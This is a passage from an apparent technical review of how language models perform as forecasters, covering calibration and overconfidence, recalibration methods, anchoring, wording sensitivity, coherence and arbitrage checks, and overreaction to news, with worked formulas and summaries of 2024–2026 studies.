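People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any tendency to be too optimistic, because confidence follows difficulty less closely than accuracy does. A new model that answers more of the questions correctly will therefore seem less overconfident, even if it is no better at recognising which of its answers are likely to be wrong, which complicates comparisons between versions.

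Michael and colleagues also found that the five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on the life-table task, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. This contradicts Nel's conclusion about reasoning, but neither study isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training and developer.

The best-known evidence of overconfidence comes from *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, but the chatbots it tested were fairly well calibrated when forecasting. Over nine weeks of American football games, ChatGPT-3.5 picked 66.4% of the winners and had estimated it would pick 67.1%. Google's Bard picked 56.7% over ten weeks and had estimated 65.7%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Bard's successor, Gemini, averaged 6.13 correct picks in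 nine Oscar categories, exactly as many as it had estimated. The human participants were no better calibrated on either the football games or the Oscars.

The large errors came from a drawing game. Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. The university's summary, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports this failure in detail but omits that the forecasts were well calibrated.

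These chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, and the football study has few predictions from each. Still, ChatGPT's predictions in that study are another example of good calibration with little resolution. When a correct and an incorrect prediction are picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Calibration can depend as much on the type of question as on the model. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about future scientific advances. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of only 0.033 and 0.022 when they chose which of several approaches would produce an advance. Every model was overconfident about whether an advance would happen at all, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31.

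### More capable models and growth that stops

A yes-or-no question tests a forecast at only one point. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested whole distributions for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as infections in an epidemic. Each model received the early part of a series and gave five percentiles for a later value. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding, according to the model.

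The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold *z*:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if *z* is at least the actual outcome *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

On 50 simulated epidemics, models that ranked higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability tended to make worse forecasts (the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62). On series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, so a collapse alone doesn't cause the problem. The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and projected it further. Their lower percentiles hardly moved, but their 90th percentile rose with the trend and was far above the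 outcome when growth stopped.

Their ranges were therefore not too narrow, so a test for overprecision could miss the error. A yes-or-no question could miss it too. Suppose two models each give a 60% chance that weekly cases will exceed 1,000, but one puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 and the other at 500,000. If cases fall to 200, both get the same Brier score, even though the second forecast would have been far worse for planning hospital capacity. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of +0.45) but worse on long-range distributions (−0.42).

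Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern for COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those episodes because the trend broke. The measles data are a fairer test because they cover 1,339 seasons in individual US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, whether or not the outbreak was severe. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.03). Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no such reversal.

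Capability may not be the cause, since newer models also differ in how their developers trained them. The researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to separate the effects of capability and training. Both greater size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the forecasts worse.

In most of these tests, the models saw only unlabelled numbers and had little scope to reason. A forecaster with search would usually have context for the numbers, which sometimes helps. When the researchers named the country and start date for COVID-19, the more capable models became the better forecasters. Naming the context made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's response on Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

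### The New York turnout forecast

Opus 4.6 has also been underconfident. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a case from the BTF-2 audit. In October 2025 the agent had to forecast whether New York City's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. It found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gave an estimate of 1.34 million. It then called this ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance, but more than 2 million people voted.

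Doubt about the ratio does not justify a forecast of 25%. If 1.34 million is the middle estimate, the chance of exceeding 1.3 million is above 50%. More uncertainty moves that chance closer to 50%, but not below it. With a standard error of 200,000 ballots, for example, it would be about 58%. To get to 25%, the agent needed some reason to expect a lower turnout, and Schwarz reports none.

A calibration test would misclassify this error as overconfidence, because a 25% chance of "yes" is 75% confidence in "no". The agent was underconfident only in its own calculation, and detecting that requires comparing its reasoning with the final number.

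In another of Schwarz's examples, Opus described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution and gave this an 8% chance. The council adopted one that way in November. Opus also gave a 10% chance to direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, shortly before Donald Trump telephoned Nicolás Maduro. These two cases may reflect a general lean towards "no" more than a lack of confidence, and the audit cannot show how common such cases are. Another example, an 85% forecast that the Argentine peso would fall further than it did, is plain overconfidence.

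*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measures a similar error across many poker decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify the bet, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In 218 of its errors, Haiku broke the rule it had just stated although its inputs were sound. All but one of these moves were more cautious than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner made them much less often.

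A forecasting probe could work the same way. The agent would state its middle estimate and margin of error, and a program would calculate the probability they imply and compare it with the agent's forecast. The probe would need to score both probabilities over many questions, because an agent that distrusts a rough calculation may often be right.

### Recalibration

Developers can correct miscalibration without changing the model. They collect past forecasts with known outcomes, calculate how often the events given each probability happened, and adjust new forecasts to match. In the example above, a forecast of 90% would become 75%.

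Nel names three methods for recalibrating forecasts. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a forecast, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. A constant of 2 turns 90% into 75%, 99% into 91% and 60% into 55%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also correct a lean towards "yes" or "no". Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. It is the most flexible of the three and usually needs the most data. The developer fits each method to past forecasts and needs a separate set of forecasts to test the result.

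In the worked example, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. It cannot lower the score further because it does not help the forecaster tell events apart. On BTF-2, perfect recalibration would have improved the Brier score of Opus 4.6 by only about 0.005 and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 0.012. Liptay and colleagues used recalibration in their stronger forecaster, whose calibration term was 0.002, but more of its advantage over Opus came from better resolution than from better calibration.

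Recalibration doesn't make overconfidence harmless either. Suppose that a model's 80% forecasts come true 65% of the time on hard questions and 95% of the time on easy ones. If the past record contains equal numbers of both, the model looks perfectly calibrated and recalibration changes nothing. A government that asks only hard questions will then get overconfident answers. The correction also treats all 25% forecasts alike, so it can't single out one that contradicts the agent's own calculation, as in the New York case. Correcting the upper tail of growth forecasts would require a record with enough collapses in it, and few real series contain many. Recalibration also adjusts only the probabilities in a report, so the prose stays as confident as before.

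A newly released model has no record of its own until developers build one by pastcasting. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes a remedy that needs no record. It reports that six downloadable models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence improved calibration by up to 26%. The tests used standard benchmarks, not forecasts.

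Reusing the previous model's correction is risky. If the new model's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, the old correction lowers them to 75% and adds 0.0225 to the Brier score, the same amount that the old model's overconfidence added.

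## Anchoring and dependence on how a question is framed

A forecast should depend only on the evidence and the meaning of the question. If it also depends on a stray number in the prompt or on the wording, two analysts with the same evidence can get different answers from the same model. Four separate faults can cause this, and people often confuse them. The examples here use invented probabilities for the question of whether British growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%.

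| Fault | What it might look like | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: the forecast moves towards a number that carries no information | 30% normally, but 45% after the prompt mentions that a random-number generator produced 80 | Compare the effects of a random number and an informative one |
| Wording sensitivity: equivalent questions get different forecasts | 30% for "exceed 0.6%", 40% for "be higher than 0.6%" | Ask paraphrases of the same question |
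| Response bias: a standing lean towards "yes" or "no" | 45% that growth will exceed 0.6% and 70% that it will not, with a similar excess on other questions | Ask many questions and their negations |
| Incoherence: the forecasts break the rules of probability | 30% for growth above 0.6%, 35% for growth above 0.8% | Ask sets of logically related questions |

A forecaster that leans towards "yes" is also incoherent, because the probabilities it gives a question and its negation add up to more than 100%. Forecasts can also be incoherent without leaning either way on average, if these totals are above 100% for some questions and below it for others.

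### When a forecaster should follow a number

Forecasters are often right to move towards a number they are given. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench provides the market price, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes as the most powerful single input. A forecaster that only repeats this price scores about 81.5 on the Brier Index, compared with 50 for one that always answers 0.5.

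How much weight a forecaster should give the market price depends on the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system and calculates which weighting of its forecasts and the market price best matches the outcomes. On ForecastBench, where the system was more accurate than the market, including the price did not improve accuracy. On a harder set of market questions, the price was more accurate than the system, but the best combination still gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone.

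A rumour in the news or a user's own guess may carry some information, so an experiment needs to use an uninformative number to show that a model is anchoring.

### Random and informative anchors

Researchers usually test for anchoring by asking a model for the same estimate with and without an anchor. In the anchored version in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the model first has to compare the quantity with a given number. Experiments have found anchoring effects in many models. Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared answers after high and low hints, and 151 of 162 differences were in the direction of the hints. Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly positive effects of widely varying size in six open models. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), most models were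 at least as susceptible as people, although larger models and reasoning models were less affected.

A shift alone does not show whether the model treated the number as evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separates the two possibilities by presenting identical numbers in two ways. The model has to estimate a factual quantity. In one version the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other to a reliable reference source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. An index measures how much of the distance between the anchors appears in the estimates:

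AI = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. If a model answers 330 after the high anchor and 270 after the low one, the natural log of the ratio is 0.20 for the answers and 0.81 for the anchors, so the index is 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25. Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for the reference source shows whether the model distinguishes between them.

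With random numbers, the small downloadable model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so it followed them almost completely. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of only 0.04, and the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. However, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many questions correctly in a preliminary round for Jhang to test them formally. A model that can recall the right value doesn't need to rely on either number, so a low index may reflect knowledge more than resistance to anchoring. Questions about the future avoid this problem. High accuracy without an anchor doesn't establish resistance either. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with low confidence in their answers remain susceptible even when those answers are accurate.

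Wu and colleagues use a similar term, "anchor-point effect", for a different pattern. When they asked models to date future scientific advances, the predictions clustered on particular dates. Nobody had supplied those dates, so removing a number from the prompt would not prevent the clustering.

### Equivalent wordings

A prompt's phrasing can affect the answer even when the prompt contains no misleading number. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several versions of a text-labelling prompt, all intended to mean the same thing. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance, but turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points. A version with rearranged clauses gave results that differed from those of the other versions by 8.4 to 28.1 points. Forecasting is a different task, so the effects on forecasts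 could be larger or smaller.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models give consistent forecasts when a question is paraphrased. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on more than half of the pairs. Forecasts of 50% and 60% were just far enough apart to count as a failure. Some of these failures probably come from ordinary variation between runs, which Opus 4.6 also showed on BTF-2. A paraphrase test should therefore also repeat the original wording several times, and count only variation beyond that seen among the repeats.

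Someone also has to check that the paraphrases are equivalent. Replacing "strike" with "attack" in the question about Venezuela might have changed which events counted, in which case a different forecast would have been correct. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relationship.

### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

Suppose 60 of 100 questions resolve as "no". A program that always answers "no" gets 60% of them right with no forecasting skill. If a tester also asks the negation of every question, the program gets 40% of those right, and its average across both versions is 50%. A model that can predict the events does well on both versions.

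Wu and colleagues tested models' forecasts of whether a scientific advance would happen. They combined accuracy on original and altered questions in the same way, and corrected for each model's lean towards "yes" or "no". The six models' corrected scores ranged from 45.3% to 52.6%, while guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes", and most of the others towards "no". DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced but still scored only 48.0%, so removing the lean would not be enough to make a model accurate.

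Wu and colleagues add that always answering "no" would score 57.03%, better than any of the models. This comparison is unfair to the models, because always answering "no" is right on exactly one of a question and its negation, so it would score 50% after the same correction. Better scores were possible, since people who saw the same evidence as GPT-4o answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions about 100 events in AI research correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model. Some of the events had already happened, so a few participants may have unknowingly relied on memory, although they were told to skip any events they recognised.

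Some altered questions are not exact negations of the originals. One original question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid strengthened pain relief in mice without increasing side effects. The altered version asked whether they would show the same chemical preference without stronger pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the original and "yes" to the altered question, and both answers were wrong. Researchers might have shown neither result, so such a pair can test accuracy but can't prove that two forecasts contradict each other.

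The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o. At least part of this comes from the choice of questions, which included only advances published by March 2026. A sound forecast allows for long delays, so it will look too late when tested only on events that happened before a cutoff.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use pairs of opposite outcomes to look for a bias in probabilities. Sixteen models estimated the chances of success and failure in 60 invented scenarios, such as a student passing or not passing an exam. If s⁺ is the percentage for success and s⁻ the percentage for failure, the score for a scenario is:

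Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

The formula for skew is equivalent to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, so swapping success and failure does not change it. Cho and Koshiyama nevertheless interpret a positive skew as optimism and a negative skew as pessimism. A model that gives every student an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing has a skew of zero, even if most of them fail. Cho and Koshiyama's own example of a distorted judgement, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a skew of −15, so it would count as pessimistic even though the model gives success a much higher probability than failure.

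The skew is better understood as a lean towards or away from whichever outcome the question names, and the results are still useful when read that way. For fourteen of the sixteen models, the probabilities of success and failure added up to more than 100%, by an average of 4.2 to 16.6 points depending on the model. The totals fell short of 100% by 5.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus's shortfall is consistent with its low forecasts for the UN ceasefire resolution and for contact between Washington and Caracas. When the scenario stated the true rate, for example an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. This is another case where following a supplied number is correct.

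The lean can also change between versions of a model. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with versions that developers had trained further as assistants. This training reduced the lean in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and increased it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. As with calibration, a correction for one version may therefore make the next one worse.

### The arbitrage measure

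Negation is the simplest of the logical relationships that must hold between forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built ten checks from such relationships. For each check, they take questions from forecasting platforms or news articles, generate related questions, and ask the model each one separately. The checks don't require known outcomes, so they can be run as soon as a model is available.

To measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks the rules, the researchers calculate the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, and accepts bets at those prices. The bettor sells the forecaster one ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if A happens, and another for 0.50 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 1.10 and pays out 1, because exactly one ticket wins, which leaves a guaranteed profit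 of 0.10. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

The published measure gives a smaller number because it assumes that prices move as the bettor trades. It uses a logarithmic market maker, which rewards a trader for moving a price in the right direction. Moving the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not. The measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a question with probability *p* and its negation with probability *q*, it is:

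V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

In the example, the trader does best by moving A from 0.60 to about 0.55 and "not A" from 0.50 to about 0.45, and earns about 0.01 whether or not A happens. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01. Because of the logarithm, V is larger for errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.6 and 0.5 do, but V is about 0.057, more than five times as large. The larger value makes sense because an event with a 1% chance is very different from one with an 11% chance.

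The results for five of the ten checks are below. The first figure in each pair is for questions from forecasting platforms, and the second is for questions generated from news articles.

| Check | Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation between V and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal probabilities | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
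| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters had worse Brier scores. Violations of the conditional check correlated strongly with Brier scores on both sets of questions, while violations of the negation check correlated negatively on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. Their models also date from 2024. Cho and Koshiyama tested five more recent models and found that at most 10% of answers broke the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A. But in 27% to 47% of another set of tests, the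 probability moved in the wrong direction when the evidence for an outcome got stronger or weaker.

Results also depend on whether the tester asks related questions together or separately. Jhang gave models a character sketch and asked for the probabilities of an unlikely statement B and of "B and A". In the four configurations with confirmed results, the probability of "B and A" relative to that of B was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the questions came in separate calls than when they came in one prompt. A model that sees related questions together can make its answers agree. Separate calls are closer to real use, where a ministry may ask about a ceasefire on Monday and about a collapse of the talks on Thursday.

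### Coherence without accuracy

A model that always answers 0.5 gives a question and its negation probabilities that sum to 1, so no bettor can exploit the pair. It gives paraphrases the same probability, anchors don't change its answer, and it favours neither yes nor no. But its forecasts are uninformative, and its Brier score is always 0.25. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this model would pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Substituting 0.5 into the other rules shows that it would pass seven of the ten checks overall. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

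More coherence checks can rule out this particular model, but no number of them can guarantee accuracy. A forecaster that put all its probability on one detailed but false account of the coming year could pass all ten checks and have a Brier score far worse than 0.25. A failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, because a perfect forecaster would be coherent. Since passing proves much less, a coherence probe needs to be paired with a test of accuracy or resolution, as a calibration probe does.

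Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted the answers to make them more consistent. This improved its results on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why such adjustments can fail. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the adjustment makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. It might be possible to tell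 which forecast to trust from the reasoning behind each one, but not from logic alone.

The researchers tested this idea on GPT-5.1 with search, using ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, another model wrote its negation, a set of alternative outcomes and a series of stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered them all separately. Its probabilities for a question and its negation typically added up to a total about 22 percentage points away from 100%. A smaller model trained for the purpose then read all the forecasts and explanations together and revised the probabilities. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Without the explanations, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

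Simpler methods did less well. Making the smallest adjustments that satisfied the rules removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction but worsened the Brier score by 4.0%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6% and cut violations by 42% to 53%, which suggests much of the incoherence is random variation between runs. Recalibrating with Platt scaling slightly worsened accuracy and made the probabilities of alternative outcomes less coherent, so developers who recalibrate a model should rerun the coherence checks.

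### Instructions against bias

Simply telling a model to avoid an error may not help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain forecasting prompt, using four models and 100 ForecastBench questions from December 2024. Warnings about anchoring and overconfidence changed the Brier score by 0.001 or less. A warning about round numbers worsened it by 0.011, which could be chance. Instructions to use Bayesian reasoning and to propose, evaluate and select an answer clearly did harm, worsening the score by 0.030 and 0.033 respectively.

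This experiment measured accuracy, and the prompts contained no planted anchors, so it cannot show whether the warning reduced anchoring. The warning did seem to move forecasts closer to 50%, from an average of 13.4 points away with the plain prompt to 11.9, but the models may just have become more cautious. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Other experiments suggest that instructions can help a little. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, and its average estimate fell by 3.6 points. They compare this with its skew of 10 points and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. The comparison is loose, because the skew also depends on how the estimates of failure changed. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and asked what they would have predicted beforehand. Telling them to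 set the outcome aside reduced the shift towards it by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at a high effort setting.

Jhang's main experiment tested another simple remedy, asking for five estimates with weights and taking their weighted average. On random anchors, this reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. Only one of 45 tests planned in advance, across five configurations and several kinds of bias, showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang considered important, and that effect was an increase in error. In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights made the estimates themselves worse, increasing errors by 2 to 4 points even when Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average.

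## Overweighting recent news, and the opposite error

A forecaster shows recency bias if it changes its forecast more than recent news warrants. The opposite error is overuse of base rates, where a forecaster sticks to a past pattern after the process behind it has changed. An agent that searches before it forecasts can make either mistake, because it has to decide how much each article should change its forecast.

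The right move depends on how much more likely the news would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

odds after the news = odds before × P(news if yes) / P(news if no)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a strike at 30%, then reads that the union has hired a stadium for a rally. If such reports are three times as common before strikes as before settlements, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, and the forecast should rise to 56%. A forecaster that raises it to 80% has overreacted, and one that raises it only to 35% has underreacted.

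This standard is hard to apply to a single forecast because nobody knows that the ratio is three. Two careful people might estimate it at two and at five, which would give forecasts of 46% and 68%. The outcome doesn't resolve this either, because if the strike never happens, both 80% and 56% will look like overreactions. A forecaster that had already allowed for the rally shouldn't change its forecast at all.

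### Measuring overreaction

One solution is to generate artificial data, so that the right forecast is known. In an experiment first run on people, a computer generates a series in which a fixed fraction of each value's distance from the long-run average, called the persistence, carries over to the next value, plus random noise. If the persistence is 0.5 and the latest value is 100 above average, the best forecast for the next one is 50 above. A forecaster who says 80 above is overreacting. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B overreacted at all six levels of persistence tested, and most at the lowest. But *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that large, advanced models judged persistence about correctly in the same kind of experiment, while smaller ones made errors similar to people's.

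With real news, researchers need many forecasts and a different test. A forecaster that uses its information properly can't predict the direction of its own next change, because if it expected to raise its forecast tomorrow, it should raise it today. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this idea in two ways, one of which is to check how each change relates to the forecast before it. The agent is overreacting if high forecasts tend to fall and low ones to rise, and it is entrenched in its view if high forecasts tend to rise further. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this kind of entrenchment on Metaculus and Polymarket questions.

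The other test compares how much the forecasts moved with how much uncertainty they removed. For a yes-or-no question, it amounts to:

excess movement = Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [p_first(1 − p_first) − p_last(1 − p_last)]

Excess movement averages zero for a rational forecaster, and a positive average suggests overreaction. A forecast that goes from 50% to 80% and back has an excess movement of 0.18. One such sequence doesn't establish overreaction, since two pieces of real news may have pointed in opposite directions. Random variation between runs also adds twice its variance to the figure at each step. If an agent's answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this adds 0.02 per step, and the agent will seem to overreact even if it weighs news perfectly.

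### The Karkar and Chopra study

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, took a simpler approach and asked models the same questions with and without news. They collected about 10,000 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, filtered them to 392 and sampled 150, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered "yes" or "no" and stated their confidence, without tools. They then answered again with up to ten news snippets from before the date of the question. The table shows accuracy without and with news; the averages are calculated from the published figures.

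| Category | Average of the four models | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 40% → 68% | 48% → 52% |
| Sports | 52% → 59% | 60% → 56% | 48% → 64% |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | 72% → 68% | 64% → 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 88% → 76% | 84% → 80% |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 72% → 64% | 64% → 48% |
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 64% → 44% | 68% → 40% |

Across all categories, average accuracy hardly changed, from 63.7% to 62.2%. GPT-5 was the only model to improve overall, from 62.7% to 66.0%.

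The most striking changes, GPT-4.1's rise in finance and DeepSeek-R1's fall in entertainment, each amount to seven questions out of 25. An accuracy figure based on 25 questions has a standard error of nearly 10 points. If the two rounds had used separate questions, a change of 28 points would be about two standard errors. A change that large would happen by chance about once in 20 comparisons, and the study makes 24. Counting how many answers changed in each direction would be a sharper test, but Karkar and Chopra do not report those counts. All four models improved in finance and three got worse in entertainment, which is somewhat better evidence of a real change. But all four answered the same 25 questions in each category, so a few unusual questions could have affected every model.

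The study's Brier scores also seem inconsistent with its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, a correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the worst possible score at 88% accuracy is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Most likely, the scoring treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes", as KalshiBench's scoring apparently did.

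This is an inference, but the paper contains some support for it. Its formula uses the probability of "yes", but its prompt asks for an answer and the confidence in that answer. The published records also mix the two. In one, the model put "yes" at 34% and answered "no", and the stored figure is 0.66, its confidence in the answer. In another, the model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.65, and the stored figure is 0.35, the probability of "yes". This problem doesn't affect the accuracy figures, which don't depend on confidence.

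### Recency bias, rumours and definition drift

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' replies and named three failure modes. For each, they give an example in which news apparently turned a right answer into a wrong one. They picked the examples knowing the outcomes and do not report how often each failure occurred.

Their example of recency bias is a question from 11 June 2025 about whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. It was not. Without news, the model put the chance at 34%. It had no figure for the index's current level, so it estimated the chance for several possible levels, giving 50% to 65% if the index was already at 6,000 or more. The forecast rose to 54% after the snippets reported that the index had returned to 6,000 and that strategists had raised their targets.

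Karkar and Chopra conclude that headlines had overwhelmed the model's earlier judgement. But 54% is within the range the model had given for that situation before it saw any headlines. If there was an error, it was probably in the range itself. Assuming the index typically moves about 1% a day, the chance of a rise of more than 0.8% in two days is roughly 28%.

The second failure mode, rumour overweighting, is treating speculation as fact. In the example, the question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. According to the main text, the model moved from "no" with 85% confidence to "yes" with 65% after reading that such tariffs were "likely". Tariffs did not exceed 150% by that date. Confusing talk with action is a plausible error, similar to Opus 4.6's mistake about the Nigerian lecturers' strike.

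However, the full record in the paper's appendix shows no such reversal. The model answers "no" both times, and its probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%. It had information that tariffs had just risen to as much as 145%, which is a good reason to consider a 150% tariff more likely. The main text also attributes the reversal to headlines from late April and May, although the question dates from 11 April. The main text may describe a different run, but the published record doesn't establish that the model overweighted rumours.

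Definition drift occurs when the model changes its interpretation of the question. When asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March, the model first assumed that MATS was an academic programme and gave a 58% chance. The search snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model then answered "no" because trade shows open registration months ahead. The correct answer was "yes". This is the most convincing of the three examples because readers can see the change of subject without knowing the outcome. The search was partly at fault, since it used only the text of the question and so found the better-known MATS.

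### Where research misleads agents

FABench provides newer evidence, from models released in 2026 that could choose their own searches. Wang and colleagues averaged the Brier scores of eight models on each question and compared the result with 0.25, the score from always forecasting 0.5. Searching improved the average from above 0.25 to below it on 41 of the 287 questions, and worsened it from below to above on 11. Another 76 questions stayed above 0.25 with or without searching, and on 28 of those no model beat the constant forecast.

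Those 76 questions should not be counted as 76 errors, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster that was 75% confident in every answer would score worse than 0.5 on a quarter of its questions. To find errors, Wang and colleagues read the research traces of eight questions and described four of them.

In one case, search corrected the models' overreliance on a base rate. They had to forecast whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. Without search, they extrapolated from a long run of holds and gave another one a 60% to 83% chance. With search, they found a split vote at the bank, guidance from its governor and rising inflation. None then gave a hold more than a 30% chance, and the bank raised the rate.

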